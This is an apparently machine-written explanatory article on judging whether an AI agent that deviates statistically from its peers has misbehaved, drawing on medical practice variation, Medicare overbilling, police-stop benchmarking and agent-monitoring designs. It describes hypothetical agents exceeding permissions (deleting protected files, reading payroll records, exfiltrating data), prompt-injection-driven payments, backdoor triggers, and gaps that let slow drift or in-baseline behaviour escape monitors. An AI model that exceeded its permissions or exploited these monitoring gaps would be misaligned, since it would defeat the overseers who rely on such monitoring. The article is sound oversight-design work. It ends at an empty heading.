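# Statistical deviation from peers as evidence of misbehavior in AI agents

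## What it means to compare an agent with its peers

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions with software tools: reading files, running commands, editing code. Organizations that run many agents cannot read everything the agents do, so monitoring systems increasingly look for the agent that behaves unlike the others, or unlike its own past. Suppose a company has a few hundred coding agents at work on its software, and one of them deletes three times as many files as similar agents do. The monitoring system raises an alarm. How much the alarm proves depends on why the agent differs, and six explanations are possible:

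1. **Chance.** Deletions vary from session to session, and in any large group some agent has the highest count.
2. **A different task mix.** Someone assigned this agent to retire old modules while its peers were adding features.
3. **A legitimate difference in method or skill.** The agent works through temporary files and tidies up afterwards, or it finds dead code that the others miss.
4. **Faulty data.** The logging tool counts every renamed file as a deletion plus a creation.
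5. **A bad baseline.** The comparison uses the wrong agents, or the right ones delete too little and leave stale files lying about.
6. **Misbehavior.** The agent removes files that its instructions told it to leave alone.

The following sections test these in turn. More than one can apply at once. For example, an agent assigned to clean up deletes a lot for good reason and may still delete something it shouldn't.

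Misbehavior here means conduct that breaks the agent's instructions, permissions or rules, whatever its cause. An agent that wipes a protected folder because it misread a path has misbehaved, even though it had no bad intent. Working in a strange way is not misbehavior if it is permitted.

An agent's *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of its steps, tool calls and results on one task. An *indicator* is the quantity used to compare agents, here files deleted per session. The *peer group* is the set of agents with which an agent is compared. The *baseline* is the spread of the indicator that the monitor's designers treat as normal, taken either from the peers or from the agent's own past. A *flag* signals that an agent or session lies outside the designers' limits, but it is not a finding of misbehavior.

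### The standard score

The usual way to put a number on a deviation is the standard score:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The observed value is the agent's own figure. The expected value is what the baseline predicts for that agent, which in the simplest case is the peer average. The standard deviation measures how widely the peers' figures spread around their average.

Suppose an agent deletes 30 files in a session, while its peers delete 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Then z = (30 − 10) / 8 = 2.5, and a system with a limit of 2 flags the agent. If the peers varied more, with a standard deviation of 20, the same 30 deletions would give z = 1, which is unremarkable because about one agent in six scores that high or higher in a bell-shaped distribution. An investigator who knows only that the agent deleted three times as many files as its peers therefore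 learns very little without knowing the spread. The expected value matters just as much. If agents with similar cleanup assignments delete 24 files on average, again with a standard deviation of 8, the score drops to 0.75 and the system no longer flags the agent, even though its behavior is the same.

A standard score compares an agent with its peers, not with a rule about how many files it should delete. *Determinants of Medical Practice Variation Among Primary Care Physicians*, the protocol for a study of family doctors, similarly distinguishes practice variation, which is a relative comparison between providers, from "overuse" and "underuse", which require an absolute comparison with a guideline or gold standard. An agent could have a score of zero and still break a rule in every session if its peers broke the rule equally often.

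### Tonsils in Vermont

Medicine has long made comparisons of this kind. In the 1930s a researcher named Glover noticed that tonsillectomy rates differed between school districts in England and Wales. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* credits him with the first such observation. Much of the later research grew out of a study in Vermont, where John Wennberg, a physician trained in epidemiology, directed a federal program to spread modern medical care across the region. He wanted to know what care people were already getting.

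Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, reported wide differences between neighboring communities in resources, spending and use of services. According to Bronner and Goodman (2022), in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, Wennberg and Gittelsohn divided Vermont into 13 "hospital service areas" by grouping towns according to the hospital their residents used most. For each area they assembled hospital discharge records, surveys and claims to Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. They expected to find places with too little care, but they found large variation in most of what they measured, even though Vermont was small and largely rural and its population was much the same everywhere.

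Tonsillectomy became the standard example. Dentzer's *Doctor Wennberg's Uncertainty Principle* (1991) puts the share of children under 16 who had the operation at 7 percent in Middlebury and 65 percent in Morrisville. Brownlee's *From Pariah to Pioneer* gives 60 percent for Stowe and 20 percent for nearby Waterbury, while Mahar's *Braveheart* gives 70 percent for Stowe. These are magazine accounts and they don't quite agree, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the gap is very large in any of them. Wennberg lived on the line between Stowe and Waterbury, and his children went to school in Waterbury. As Mahar tells it, the figures made him wonder whether his own children were at risk of too little treatment or the children of Stowe were getting too much. The comparison could not settle this, because it showed only that the towns differed.

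One possible explanation was that the patients differed, which corresponds to the task-mix explanation for AI agents. Nobody had published much direct evidence against it until the late 1970s. *A Test of Consumer Contribution to Small Area Variations in Health Care* (Wennberg and Fowler, 1977) reports a survey of about 2,300 housing units, with a response rate of 87 percent. It concentrated on six Vermont areas where hospital admissions ranged from 127 to 220 per 1,000 people. The residents were largely alike across these areas: 83 to 85 percent had health insurance, and 71 to 77 percent saw a doctor in the course of a year. Rates of chronic illness differed slightly, but the differences did not line up with hospital use. These results made the explanation much harder to sustain, although the survey compared averages, so it could not exclude every difference between patients, and it covered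 medical care in general rather than tonsils.

Wennberg called what remained "unwarranted variation", which *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (Wennberg, 2002) defines as variation that neither the type or severity of illness nor patients' preferences can explain. Love (2013), in *Variation in medical practice*, a review for New Zealand's health quality commission, objects that a category defined by what is left over has no fixed content, because it depends on which factors the analyst adjusted for, and that it can easily include chance variation. Love cites simulations by the statistician Paula Diehr in which random numbers alone produced high variation between areas whenever the operation was rare. A monitoring system has the same weakness if it labels an agent "anomalous" after adjusting for whatever the logs happen to record, because the label then covers every cause the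 designers failed to think of, and misbehavior is only one of them.

According to Dentzer, the five local doctors who performed Morrisville's tonsillectomies had no idea that their practice was far out of line with the rest of the state. They thought they were practicing good medicine. When Wennberg's group showed them the figures, they were astonished, read the medical literature and resolved to operate less. Brownlee reports that the rate fell from about 60 percent to below 10. The extreme deviation was real and worth correcting, and patients' needs did not appear to explain it. But it was not misbehavior in the sense defined above, because the doctors had broken no rule. Wennberg's group did not rule out that a few surgeons elsewhere were greedy, but found that the vast majority of doctors with high rates honestly believed the operations served their patients.

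Researchers still disagree about why doctors' habits diverge so much. Wennberg attributed the divergence to uncertainty, arguing that doctors follow local custom where nobody has tested a treatment properly. In support, Love notes that rates of hernia repair, where doctors mostly agree on when to operate, vary little from place to place, while tonsillectomy rates vary a great deal. Others reply that doctors are certain but hold opposite convictions. One group found that mammography rates varied just as much for age groups where the advice was clear as for those where it wasn't, which fits conviction better than uncertainty. The dispute matters less for judging an outlier, because a sincere practitioner can end up far from the average on either account.

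### Three categories of care

Wennberg and the group he later led at Dartmouth College sorted medical services into three categories by what should determine how often doctors use them. These categories matter for agents because the same standard score should carry very different weight in each.

*Effective care* covers treatments with strong evidence behind them that virtually every eligible patient should want. *Unwarranted Variations in the Quality of Health Care* (Wennberg and Peters, 2002) gives the right rate as 100 percent of those in need. Its example is beta blockers, a heart drug, for heart attack patients who are ideal candidates for it. Across 306 American hospital regions, the share of these patients who received the drug ranged from 5 to 92 percent and exceeded 80 percent in only eight regions. The region at 92 percent was well apart from the rest, but it was also the closest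 to the right rate. Because that rate is known, we can tell whether an outlier or its peers are at fault.

If a coding agent's instructions say to run the test suite before every merge (the step that adds a change to the shared code), the right rate is 100 percent. An agent that does so for 60 percent of its merges is wrong in the other 40 percent, whatever its peers do. Peer comparison is useful for finding such an agent, but the judgment that it misbehaved rests on the instruction.

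*Preference-sensitive care* involves a choice between acceptable treatments with different risks and benefits. Women with early breast cancer survive equally well after a lumpectomy, which removes the tumor and spares the breast, and after a mastectomy, which removes the breast. A lumpectomy usually means radiation and some risk that the cancer will return in the same place, and a mastectomy mostly avoids both. Wennberg and Peters report that the share of older women with breast cancer who had a lumpectomy ranged from under 2 percent to almost 50 percent by region. The right rate is the one that would result if well-informed patients made the choice themselves, but nobody knows that rate because doctors so often choose for them.

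For agents, a comparable case is a request to fix a slow and tangled module. One agent might patch it in place, while another rewrites it and deletes a dozen old files on the way. Both approaches are defensible, and which is better depends on whether the user wants a small change that is easy to review or a clean design. A high deletion count therefore mostly reflects a choice of method. Such deviations aren't always harmless, though. *Ethical issues with geographical variations in the provision of health care services* points out that large differences in preference-sensitive care between very similar populations still call for scrutiny, since the patients' own wishes can hardly be the cause. Likewise, an agent that always rewrites, even for users who asked for the smallest possible change, isn't responding to preferences and may well be ignoring an instruction.

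*Supply-sensitive care* includes repeat visits, specialist referrals and hospital stays for the chronically ill. Medical theory offers almost no guidance on how often these should happen, and local capacity largely determines how often they do. In Wennberg and Peters's figures, regional differences in hospital beds per person statistically account for a bit over half of the variation in admissions for medical conditions (R² = 0.56). In the last six months of life, patients in some regions served by highly reputed hospitals had fewer than four consultations each, and in others 23. Wennberg says academic physicians find this hard to believe because they cannot observe the capacity of the system around them and do not notice that it affects what they do.

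Suppose an agent is asked to find out what is publicly known about a supplier and write it up. There is no established number of searches it should run or helper agents it should start. Both numbers probably depend a good deal on the budget, time limit and tools it was given. An agent that runs five times as many searches as its peers may just have five times the allowance, in which case the deviation reflects its configuration and is almost no evidence about its conduct.

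Wennberg and Peters applied this reasoning to malpractice law. Courts had traditionally compared doctors with their peers by judging whether they followed customary practice. The two proposed a different standard for each category of care. For effective care, a doctor should be liable for failing to provide the treatment even if most colleagues also fail to. For preference-sensitive care, the test should be whether an informed patient made the choice. For supply-sensitive care, they wanted the law to protect doctors who do less than their peers, under an existing doctrine that shields a "respectable minority" of the profession.

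File deletion, the indicator in the opening case, falls into all three categories. The right rate of deletion from a protected folder is zero. Deleting old code during a rewrite is a matter of preference, and the number of temporary files an agent clears depends on how many the working environment generates. A single count of deletions per session adds these together, so a reviewer cannot tell from a high score which kind of deviation has occurred.

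### Improving a system and catching a wrongdoer

Wennberg's research mostly served to improve a whole system. Its aim was to find how much of the care in a state or a country lacks a good reason, which doesn't require finding anyone at fault. Bronner and Goodman describe a simple graph that the Dartmouth group used, with one dot for each region, which shows whether the variation comes from a few outliers or is spread across the country. In their example it is spread across the country. Disciplining those with the highest rates would then leave most of the problem in place, and the sensible remedies are better evidence, better-informed patients and feedback to everyone.

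Feedback requires few resources and is fairly safe, since a doctor who gets a misleading comparison can look into it and explain. It also has less effect than the Morrisville story suggests. Love cites a systematic review of audit and feedback in which the median improvement in compliance was 5 percent for yes-or-no outcomes and 16 percent for continuous measures.

Catching a wrongdoer is a different task because the claim concerns one individual, and evidence about groups doesn't carry over. Statisticians took up this task in earnest after the conviction of Harold Shipman, the English family doctor who murdered his patients. Love identifies the mistake as the ecological fallacy, which is reasoning from an aggregate to a conclusion about one of its members. Policies that grade individual doctors often rest on data about areas, but Wennberg and Peters report that doctors within a single region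 vary as much as the regions do. They also found very little correlation between a region's results on one measure of effective care and its results on the others, so a poor result on one measure was weak grounds for expecting poor results on the rest.

A company with a few hundred coding agents could use its deletion counts to improve the instructions the agents share or to judge a single agent. If the counts vary widely across all the agents, an engineer can rewrite the shared instructions to specify which files agents may delete and which they must keep, without accusing any agent of misbehavior. To justify suspending the one agent with a high count, someone has to open its trajectories and check which files it deleted, on whose instructions and with what permissions.

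## Choosing what to measure and whom to compare

Before the designers of a monitoring system can calculate a standard score, they have to decide what to count and whose figures to use as the baseline. Deletions per session, for example, would be a poor indicator of most kinds of misbehavior, because an agent that copies a customer list to an outside server may delete nothing.

### Five kinds of indicator

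Most indicators for agents come from *user and entity behavior analytics*, in which security teams learn how each employee, device or program normally acts and investigate deviations. Any of these indicators can change for innocent reasons.

| Indicator | Misbehavior that would move it | Innocent change that would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate: tool calls, deletions or payments per minute | An attacker takes over the agent and makes it send a burst of payments | A month-end backlog, or a tool update that turns one call into two |
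| Tool variety: how many different tools, in what proportions | The agent tries tool after tool to get around a restriction | Engineers add new tools, or a user asks for an unfamiliar kind of work |
| Data touched: which datasets, how much, sent where | The agent reads payroll records that its task doesn't require | A database migration or an audit |
| Cost per task: computing time or text processed | The agent does extra work that nobody requested | Longer documents, harder tasks or a wordier model |
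| Order of steps | The agent deletes the original before making the backup | A new workflow, or a shortcut that the rules allow |

Rates and volumes are easy to collect, but they only detect misbehavior that happens in bulk. Someone who uses an agent to steal one password file adds only one read to the agent's total. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security software, therefore combines standard scores for volume with a novelty test, which raises an alert the first time a program reads a dataset or connects to a destination. This test can raise false alarms for agents because they choose many of their own steps. An agent researching an unfamiliar supplier, for example, may visit dozens of new websites in an hour.

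Order matters because many rules for agents concern it. Two coding agents may each run the test suite ten times and merge ten changes, but if one always merges before testing, it breaks its instructions every time and the counts won't show it. The software in the same study learns which events usually follow which, ignoring timing, and raises an alert when the next event is not among the likely ones.

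The study also combines several hourly figures, such as the number of actions, refusals, destinations and bytes, in an *isolation forest*. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. It can detect an odd combination of values that are each unremarkable, but an investigator then has more trouble working out what was odd.

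Designers also have to choose the unit, such as deletions per session or per task. The agent that deleted 30 files per session, compared with its peers' 10, may have handled more tasks. If it handled 15 tasks per session and its peers handled 5, they all deleted two files per task, and it doesn't deviate by that measure.

Some misbehavior doesn't change any of these indicators. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with AI agents that employees run without approval, pairs an agent with a "behavioural twin", a program that runs the same script through the same shell with the same pattern of connections, but to a different remote service. A rule based on behavior alone has to flag both or neither. Whether a tool is authorized depends on identity and policy, so a useful log records who assigned the task and with what permissions, as well as what the agent did.

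### Absolute limits and the doctors with impossible hours

An absolute indicator compares an agent with a fixed rule or a physical limit, and needs no peers. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists several, including running a command that searches for passwords and private keys, or a program that hides data inside ordinary-looking files. Such a rule works as soon as an agent starts running, even if every peer does the same thing. But someone has to think of the rule in advance, and the measurement has to be right, as economists found when they looked for overbilling by American doctors.

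Earlier researchers had mostly looked for doctors who used the more expensive billing codes unusually often, or whose total Medicare payments were among the highest. Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, objected that differences between patients and between doctors can distort such measures. A doctor with sicker patients may rank high while billing honestly, whereas the number of hours in a week is the same for every doctor.

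Many billing codes have a typical duration. New-patient visits, for example, have five codes, ranging from 10 minutes, paid at about $31, to 60 minutes, paid at about $146. Fang and Gong estimated each doctor's weekly hours by multiplying the number of times the doctor billed each code in a year by the time it takes, adding the results and dividing by 51 working weeks. For codes without a stated time, they estimated one from Medicare's measure of the work involved, using the lowest estimate when they had several. Their data covered only the part of Medicare that pays doctors per service, which on average accounts for less than a third of a doctor's work.

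Even so, 2,292 doctors in 2012 had billed for more than 100 hours a week, about 2.7 percent of those who billed for at least 20. The 100-hour limit is a judgment about what is plausible, but 615 of these doctors had billed for more than the 168 hours in a week, which is impossible.

Matsumoto (2020), an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, then published a comment under the same title. Fang and Gong had taken some of their durations, which they believed were on-site measurements, from an interim report written before that project had any data. They had also made several programming errors, but the bigger problem was the count of services. Payment for cataract surgery covers 90 days of follow-up, which a different doctor often provides, and some of these doctors entered the number of days in the field for the number of services. Fang and Gong's method therefore counted 90 days of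 follow-up for one patient as 90 operations. By Medicare's own measure, this overstates the doctor's work by a factor of about 450.

Matsumoto found that on claims for this follow-up care, the flagged doctors reported an average count of 39 and other busy doctors a count of 10, though Medicare paid them nearly the same, $56 and $51. The habit of entering days seems to have depended mainly on which private company processed an area's claims. This is a very pure case of the faulty-data explanation, since a doctor could cross the limit because of how a regional office filled in a field.

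To estimate the total effect, Matsumoto corrected both the durations and the counts in a 5 percent sample of patients and scaled the results up:

| Weekly hours billed, 2013 | Doctors before correction | Doctors after correction | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 4,697 | 2,098 | 55% |
| Over 100 | 2,614 | 975 | 63% |
| Over 112 | 1,962 | 653 | 67% |
| Over 168 | 748 | 150 | 80% |

The decline is largest at the limit that no honest doctor could cross. Recording errors can be far larger than anything a person would dare to bill, so they collect among the most extreme figures and make those figures weaker evidence of cheating than one might expect.

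In their 2020 reply, Fang and Gong admit the errors but maintain that all their qualitative findings survive. With corrected durations, they still flag 1,845 doctors for 2012 and 1,683 for 2013, about 20 percent fewer than before. The flagged share of doctors billing at least 20 hours hardly changes, because that group shrinks by about the same proportion. They accept that the data overcount services, but argue that a 5 percent sample gives a noisy and biased estimate of the overcount, and that a regulator with complete claims wouldn't have the problem.

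The 20 percent figure corrects only the durations, so it doesn't really conflict with the 63 percent. That limit also weakens the claim that the findings survive. In the reply's corrected figures for 2013, optometrists are still 463 of the 1,683 flagged doctors, though they make up under 3 percent of the sample. Three eye procedures account for about 99 percent of the claims for follow-up care alone, and the reply's recalculation doesn't change those counts, so the overcounting probably explains why many of the optometrists were flagged. Fang and Gong are right that a regulator could fix this. Matsumoto doubts that the repaired method would work as a general screen, because claims for many common codes don't show how much of the service the billing doctor personally performed.

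The same thing can easily happen with agents. Suppose a coding agent's log contains twelve runs of a 40-minute test suite within one hour. The agent may have invented the results, it may have run the suite on twelve machines at once, or the logging tool may count each part of the suite as a run. The limit is sound, but someone still has to check what the log entries stand for.

### Three baselines

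Where no rule or physical limit applies, designers need to compare an agent with its own history, with agents in the same role, or with agents running the same model.

Comparing an agent with its own history is the best way to find sudden change. If the agent reads a web page with planted instructions and starts obeying them (an attack known as *prompt injection*), its behavior will often differ from last week's, and stable differences between agents don't affect the comparison. But every new assignment and model upgrade also looks like sudden change. An agent that has misbehaved since its first day doesn't stand out, because the misbehavior is part of its baseline, and gradual change can corrupt the baseline. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes another gap, a hidden fault in a model that causes no detectable deviation until a particular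 input triggers it. According to the survey, even then monitoring cannot distinguish the triggered response from intended behavior unless someone knows the trigger. That seems too pessimistic when the response is a burst of large payments, but it is probably right when the response resembles ordinary work.

Comparing agents within a role can expose one that was odd from the start. It also accounts for busy days, since a Monday backlog raises every agent's figures together. It fails when all the agents in the role share the same fault, and it depends heavily on how the designers define the group. "Coding agents" includes both those that add features and those that retire old modules, while "agents that retire old billing modules" may have only four members, too few to estimate a spread. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system that looks for attacks in computer activity logs, compares each suspicious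 item with harmless items that have the same label and with the single most similar item on record, whatever its label. *ProvAgent* instructs the language model making these comparisons not to treat a mismatch as an anomaly unless the behavior is itself suspicious.

Agents running the same model may do different jobs, so their figures vary widely and only large deviations stand out. This baseline is more useful for finding the cause of a deviation than for catching a single misbehaving agent. Suppose a company has 200 agents processing invoices. The 180 that run one model make about 9 tool calls per invoice, and the 20 that run another make about 14. All 20 look unusual for the role, but none looks unusual compared with its own past or with the other 19. The model is the obvious explanation, and one investigation can replace 20. That investigation may still find something wrong, such as extra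 calls that open other customers' invoices. If one of the 20 jumps from 14 calls to 30 while the others stay the same, the model is an unlikely cause, and the investigator should look for a change in that agent's instructions, its tools, its inputs or the people assigning it work.

### What Google, Amazon and one draft proposal do

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection service monitors agents that run on Google's platform. It was in private preview in September 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses statistical tests and small machine-learning models to scan the logs for unusual sessions. The second uses a language model to judge those sessions and explain each verdict in plain language. The third examines individual tool calls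 and the values the agent passed to them. All three layers work from logs, outside the agent's workflow, so they don't slow the agent down.

In Pogorelec's example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalog. The pattern is unusual, though there may be no error or explicit violation. It could be a stock check or someone copying the company's data, and the number of tool calls isn't enough to tell which.

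In this design, a deviation only selects a session for closer reading, which is a sensible use of weak evidence. But a session that looks statistically ordinary may never be read closely. Google does not state in the overview which agents or what period the first layer uses as its baseline, so a customer reading it can't tell which kinds of misbehavior would look ordinary.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives more specific advice in *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*. It recommends using each agent's own record over two to four weeks as the baseline, including how often the agent selects each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it needs and how often it hands a case to a human, along with the usual measures of speed and errors. Teams should update the baseline weekly for agents that engineers are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS warns that a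 baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It also recommends charting anomalies next to model and configuration changes, which is an easy way to find many of the innocent explanations.

Frequent updates to the baseline can hide gradual change. If an agent reads 5 percent more customer records each week and the baseline moves with it, the agent never looks more than slightly unusual, but after a year it reads over twelve times as many. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) therefore proposes keeping both a rolling 24-hour baseline, which responds quickly to recent behavior, and a 90-day reference baseline, which resists slow drift. The monitor has to measure deviation from both, and a large gap between the two is itself a warning sign.

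AEBA also has peer groups, which Sharif defines as agents with a common purpose, deployment, framework or role. A recognized authority has to sign the list of members, since an agent could otherwise claim to belong to a group with looser norms. For each event, the monitor combines four components into a score between 0 and 1: the rate of events, the mix of event types, the choice of tool and the agreement with peers. Implementers choose the weights. A score of 1 stands for the largest deviation observed during the baseline period. The drawback is that a very steady agent can reach the maximum with a small change, while an erratic one needs a drastic change.

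Sharif illustrates the scheme with a shopping agent that normally makes payments of around $40, sends 95 percent of them through one payment service, and generates about 8 events per minute. An injected prompt makes it attempt repeated $5,000 payments to a new recipient through another service, generating 15 events in 30 seconds. The payment service, recipient, rate and mix of events all deviate at once, and the monitor recommends suspending the agent. The case is convincing, but bulk orders from a new supplier that accepts only the other service could look much the same. AEBA handles one kind of innocent change by requiring a signed record of every software or model update, so the monitor can tell announced changes from unexplained ones. Sharif concedes that the framework cannot detect a malicious agent that always stays within its baseline.

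AEBA is one author's proposal and is not a standard. Sharif, who works at a company called CyberSecAI, submitted it as an Internet-Draft, a working document that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) distributes and that expires after six months. The IETF's status page for the April version lists both the publication stream and the intended status as "None". The August version expires in February 2027.

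### Agents with no history

A new agent has no past to deviate from, and a test for novelty is useless because everything it does is new. Its role then has to supply the baseline. As the agent's own record grows, a monitor can shift weight toward it with a standard statistical formula:

expected value = w × (agent's own average) + (1 − w) × (role average), where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of sessions so far, and k determines how slowly the weight w shifts toward the agent's own record. Suppose k is 10, the role average is 10 deletions per session, and a new agent averages 30. After 5 sessions, w is one third and the expected value is about 17. After 40 sessions, w is 0.8 and the expected value is 26. By then the agent's own habits, good or bad, largely determine what counts as normal, so the monitor should also keep comparing the agent directly with the role average.

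The formula doesn't work for agents that start, do one job and disappear, because they can't provide two weeks of data, or even a second session. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a software company's security chief, who gave the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic and still be unable to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process several layers up created the agent.

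For short-lived agents, the practical solution is to keep the record for something that lasts longer, such as the template they start from, the account they use or the parent agent that creates them. The records of ten thousand 30-second agents from one template make an excellent baseline for the next agent. This requires the log to link each agent to its origin. In AEBA, the parent signs a record of every agent it creates, and the new agent's permissions may not exceed the parent's. Sharif also lets an agent carry a signed baseline to another host, so the new host doesn't have to build one from scratch. Absolute rules, such as a ban on searching for passwords, matter most for short-lived agents because applying them requires no history.

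### How well organizations say they manage

In November 2026 Pogorelec reported on an Abnormal AI survey of security professionals. Nearly half said their organizations were "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for normal agent behavior, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. Roughly half said they keep baselines for AI agents, compared with 76 percent for user sign-ins.

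The survey comes from Abnormal AI, which sells behavioral security products and so gains if customers believe they have a problem. The answers are also self-ratings, and some seem inconsistent. About 72 percent of respondents considered their organizations better prepared to detect unusual behavior from non-human identities (the accounts that software uses) than from people, although fewer keep baselines for those accounts than for people. The split over effectiveness, with hardly anyone in the middle, may largely be between organizations that have agent baselines and those that have none. A team that rates its baselines highly may still not know how much misbehavior those baselines miss.

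## Allowing for differences in the work assigned

Even agents in the same role can have different mixes of tasks. The standard remedy, which comes from hospital statistics, is to estimate what typical peers would have done with the same tasks and compare the agent with that figure instead of the plain peer average.

### Observed and expected rates

Suppose the indicator is the share of tasks in which an agent deletes files. The peers delete files in 7 percent of cleanup tasks and 1 percent of other tasks. One sixth of their tasks are cleanup, so their overall rate is (1/6 × 7) + (5/6 × 1) = 2 percent.

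Agent A deletes files in 6 percent of its tasks, three times the peer rate, but 80 percent of its work is cleanup. Peers delete files in 7 percent of cleanup tasks and 1 percent of other tasks, so with A's task mix they would delete files in (0.8 × 7) + (0.2 × 1) = 5.8 percent of tasks. Dividing A's observed rate by this expected rate gives an *observed-to-expected ratio* of 1.03. Agent B's rate is 2 percent, the same as its peers', so comparing the overall rates gives no reason to look at B. But B does no cleanup, and peers doing its work would delete files in only 1 percent of tasks, half of B's rate.

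| Agent | Share of cleanup tasks | Observed rate | Expected rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 6% | 5.8% | 1.03 |
| B | 0% | 2% | 1% | 2.00 |

After adjustment, A looks ordinary, while B deletes files twice as often as expected for its tasks. B's excess may still be chance, since it amounts to one extra task with deletions out of 100.

The overall ratio can also hide unusual behavior by A in one type of task. Suppose A deletes files in 7 percent of its cleanup tasks, exactly like its peers, and in 2 percent of its other tasks, exactly like B. Its overall rate is then (0.8 × 7) + (0.2 × 2) = 6 percent, so its ratio is still 1.03. A may be doing what made B look suspicious, but in too small a share of its work to change the ratio much. A reviewer should therefore check each type of task separately before clearing an agent.

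Real work comes in far more than two types. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) describes how hospital statisticians adjust for differences between patients. They fit one regression model to the patients of all hospitals together, use it to estimate each patient's probability of dying, and add up these probabilities to get the expected deaths at each hospital. A hospital's *standardized mortality ratio* is its observed deaths divided by its expected deaths, usually multiplied by 100.

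Such ratios are less comparable with each other than they look. In an example from Nicholl and colleagues, 80 percent of high-risk patients and 20 percent of low-risk patients die at each of two hospitals, while the national figures are 90 and 10 percent. The hospital with 40 percent high-risk patients gets a ratio of 105, and the one with 30 percent gets 112. The ratios differ, despite identical death rates for each type of patient, because each ratio weights those rates by the hospital's own mix of patients.

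The textbook solution applies the same weights to every hospital, but that fails if a hospital has no patients of some type, just as agent B has no cleanup tasks. Nicholl and colleagues instead group patients into 10 or 20 bands by predicted risk, whatever their illness, and give each band the same weight at every hospital. For 146 English hospitals, this gave almost the same results as the ordinary ratios, so the problem may be small when everyone does broadly similar work. Agents can be much more specialized than general hospitals, so the ratios are probably a worse guide for ranking them.

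Task mix matters for real coding agents. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five agents and counted how many the projects accepted. Comparing agents on acceptance raises the same difficulty as comparing them on conduct, though acceptance doesn't measure good conduct. Projects accepted 84 percent of routine chores and 55 percent of performance improvements. Overall, they accepted 78 percent of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 62 percent from Cognition's Devin. On test-writing tasks Devin did better, with 65 percent accepted to Codex's 60, but the difference was not statistically significant. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) likewise reports higher acceptance for documentation and build configuration than for new features and bug fixes.

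But task mix doesn't explain everything. On bug fixes alone, projects accepted 83 percent of Codex's changes and 46 percent of Devin's, a wider gap than the one between chores and performance work. Some of the difference between the two agents might be due to different kinds of bugs or stricter projects, but the category "bug fix" is too broad to tell.

### A benchmark for each police officer

New York's police department has faced the same problem with its officers. The share of black and Hispanic people among those an officer stops depends heavily on where and when the officer works. *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias* (Ridgeway and MacDonald, 2009) therefore built a separate benchmark for each officer from colleagues' stops, using data on 500,000 pedestrian stops in 2006.

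They first weighted the colleagues' stops to resemble the officer's own. Suppose an officer made 80 stops at night around one subway station and 20 by day downtown. Colleagues made 200 stops at that station at night and 1,800 downtown by day. Black or Hispanic people accounted for 75 percent of the colleagues' night stops and 40 percent of their day stops, or 43.5 percent overall. Each night stop gets a weight of 80/200 = 0.4 and each day stop a weight of 20/1,800 = 0.011. The weighted average is 68 percent, so an officer with a share of 70 percent differs little from colleagues.

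Actual stops differ in too many ways to sort into two groups, so a statistical model estimates the *propensity score* p, the probability that this officer, rather than a colleague, made a stop with given features. Each stop by a colleague then gets the weight p / (1 − p). In the example, p is 80/280 for a night stop, which gives the same weight of 0.4.

Weighting seldom produces a perfect match. The colleagues' stops may still fall slightly earlier in the evening, for instance. The second step corrects for the remaining mismatch with a regression that predicts whether the stopped person is black or Hispanic from the features of the stop, with an extra term for the officer. The combined estimate is *doubly robust*, meaning it is right if either the weighting model or the regression is right. It can still be wrong if both leave out a relevant factor.

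Ridgeway and MacDonald decided which officers to flag using a *false discovery rate*, an estimate of the share of flags that are mistaken. Of nearly 3,000 officers who regularly stopped pedestrians, they flagged 15 whose stops involved black and Hispanic people at a rate well above the benchmark. They describe these 15 as potential problem officers because the data can't establish more than that.

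For a coding agent, the counterparts of time and place would be the code repository, the type of request, the user and the tools available. A monitoring team could weight other agents' tasks to match the agent's own mix of these. This would be more precise than a comparison with "coding agents" in general, and it wouldn't require a peer group with exactly the same job.

### Differences that nobody recorded

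An adjustment can account only for what is in the data. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank whose lending officers consider applicants' payment history. If payment history differs by race and the researcher's data leave it out, an even-handed bank can look discriminatory. Similarly, some doctors' extreme billing was due to their nursing-home patients.

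Analysts can't adjust for a factor missing from the logs, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to explain a difference between agents. Suppose agent B deletes files in 2 percent of its non-cleanup tasks, its peers do so in 1 percent, and the logs don't distinguish database migrations from other work. If all agents delete files in 5.5 percent of migrations and 0.5 percent of other non-cleanup tasks, migrations would have to make up 10 percent of the peers' non-cleanup work and 30 percent of B's to explain the whole difference. An engineer can check this by reading a sample of B's requests. Jung and colleagues use a more general version of this *sensitivity analysis*. They assume a hidden factor and vary how common and influential it is to see when their conclusion changes.

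Analysts often treat any difference that remains after adjusting for the work assigned as a difference in quality. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* calls this error the "case-mix adjustment fallacy". Love pointed out that the remaining difference also depends on which factors are adjusted for, so it is worth trying several reasonable methods. If an agent stands out under only one of them, that is weak evidence of misbehavior.

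### When the same label means different things

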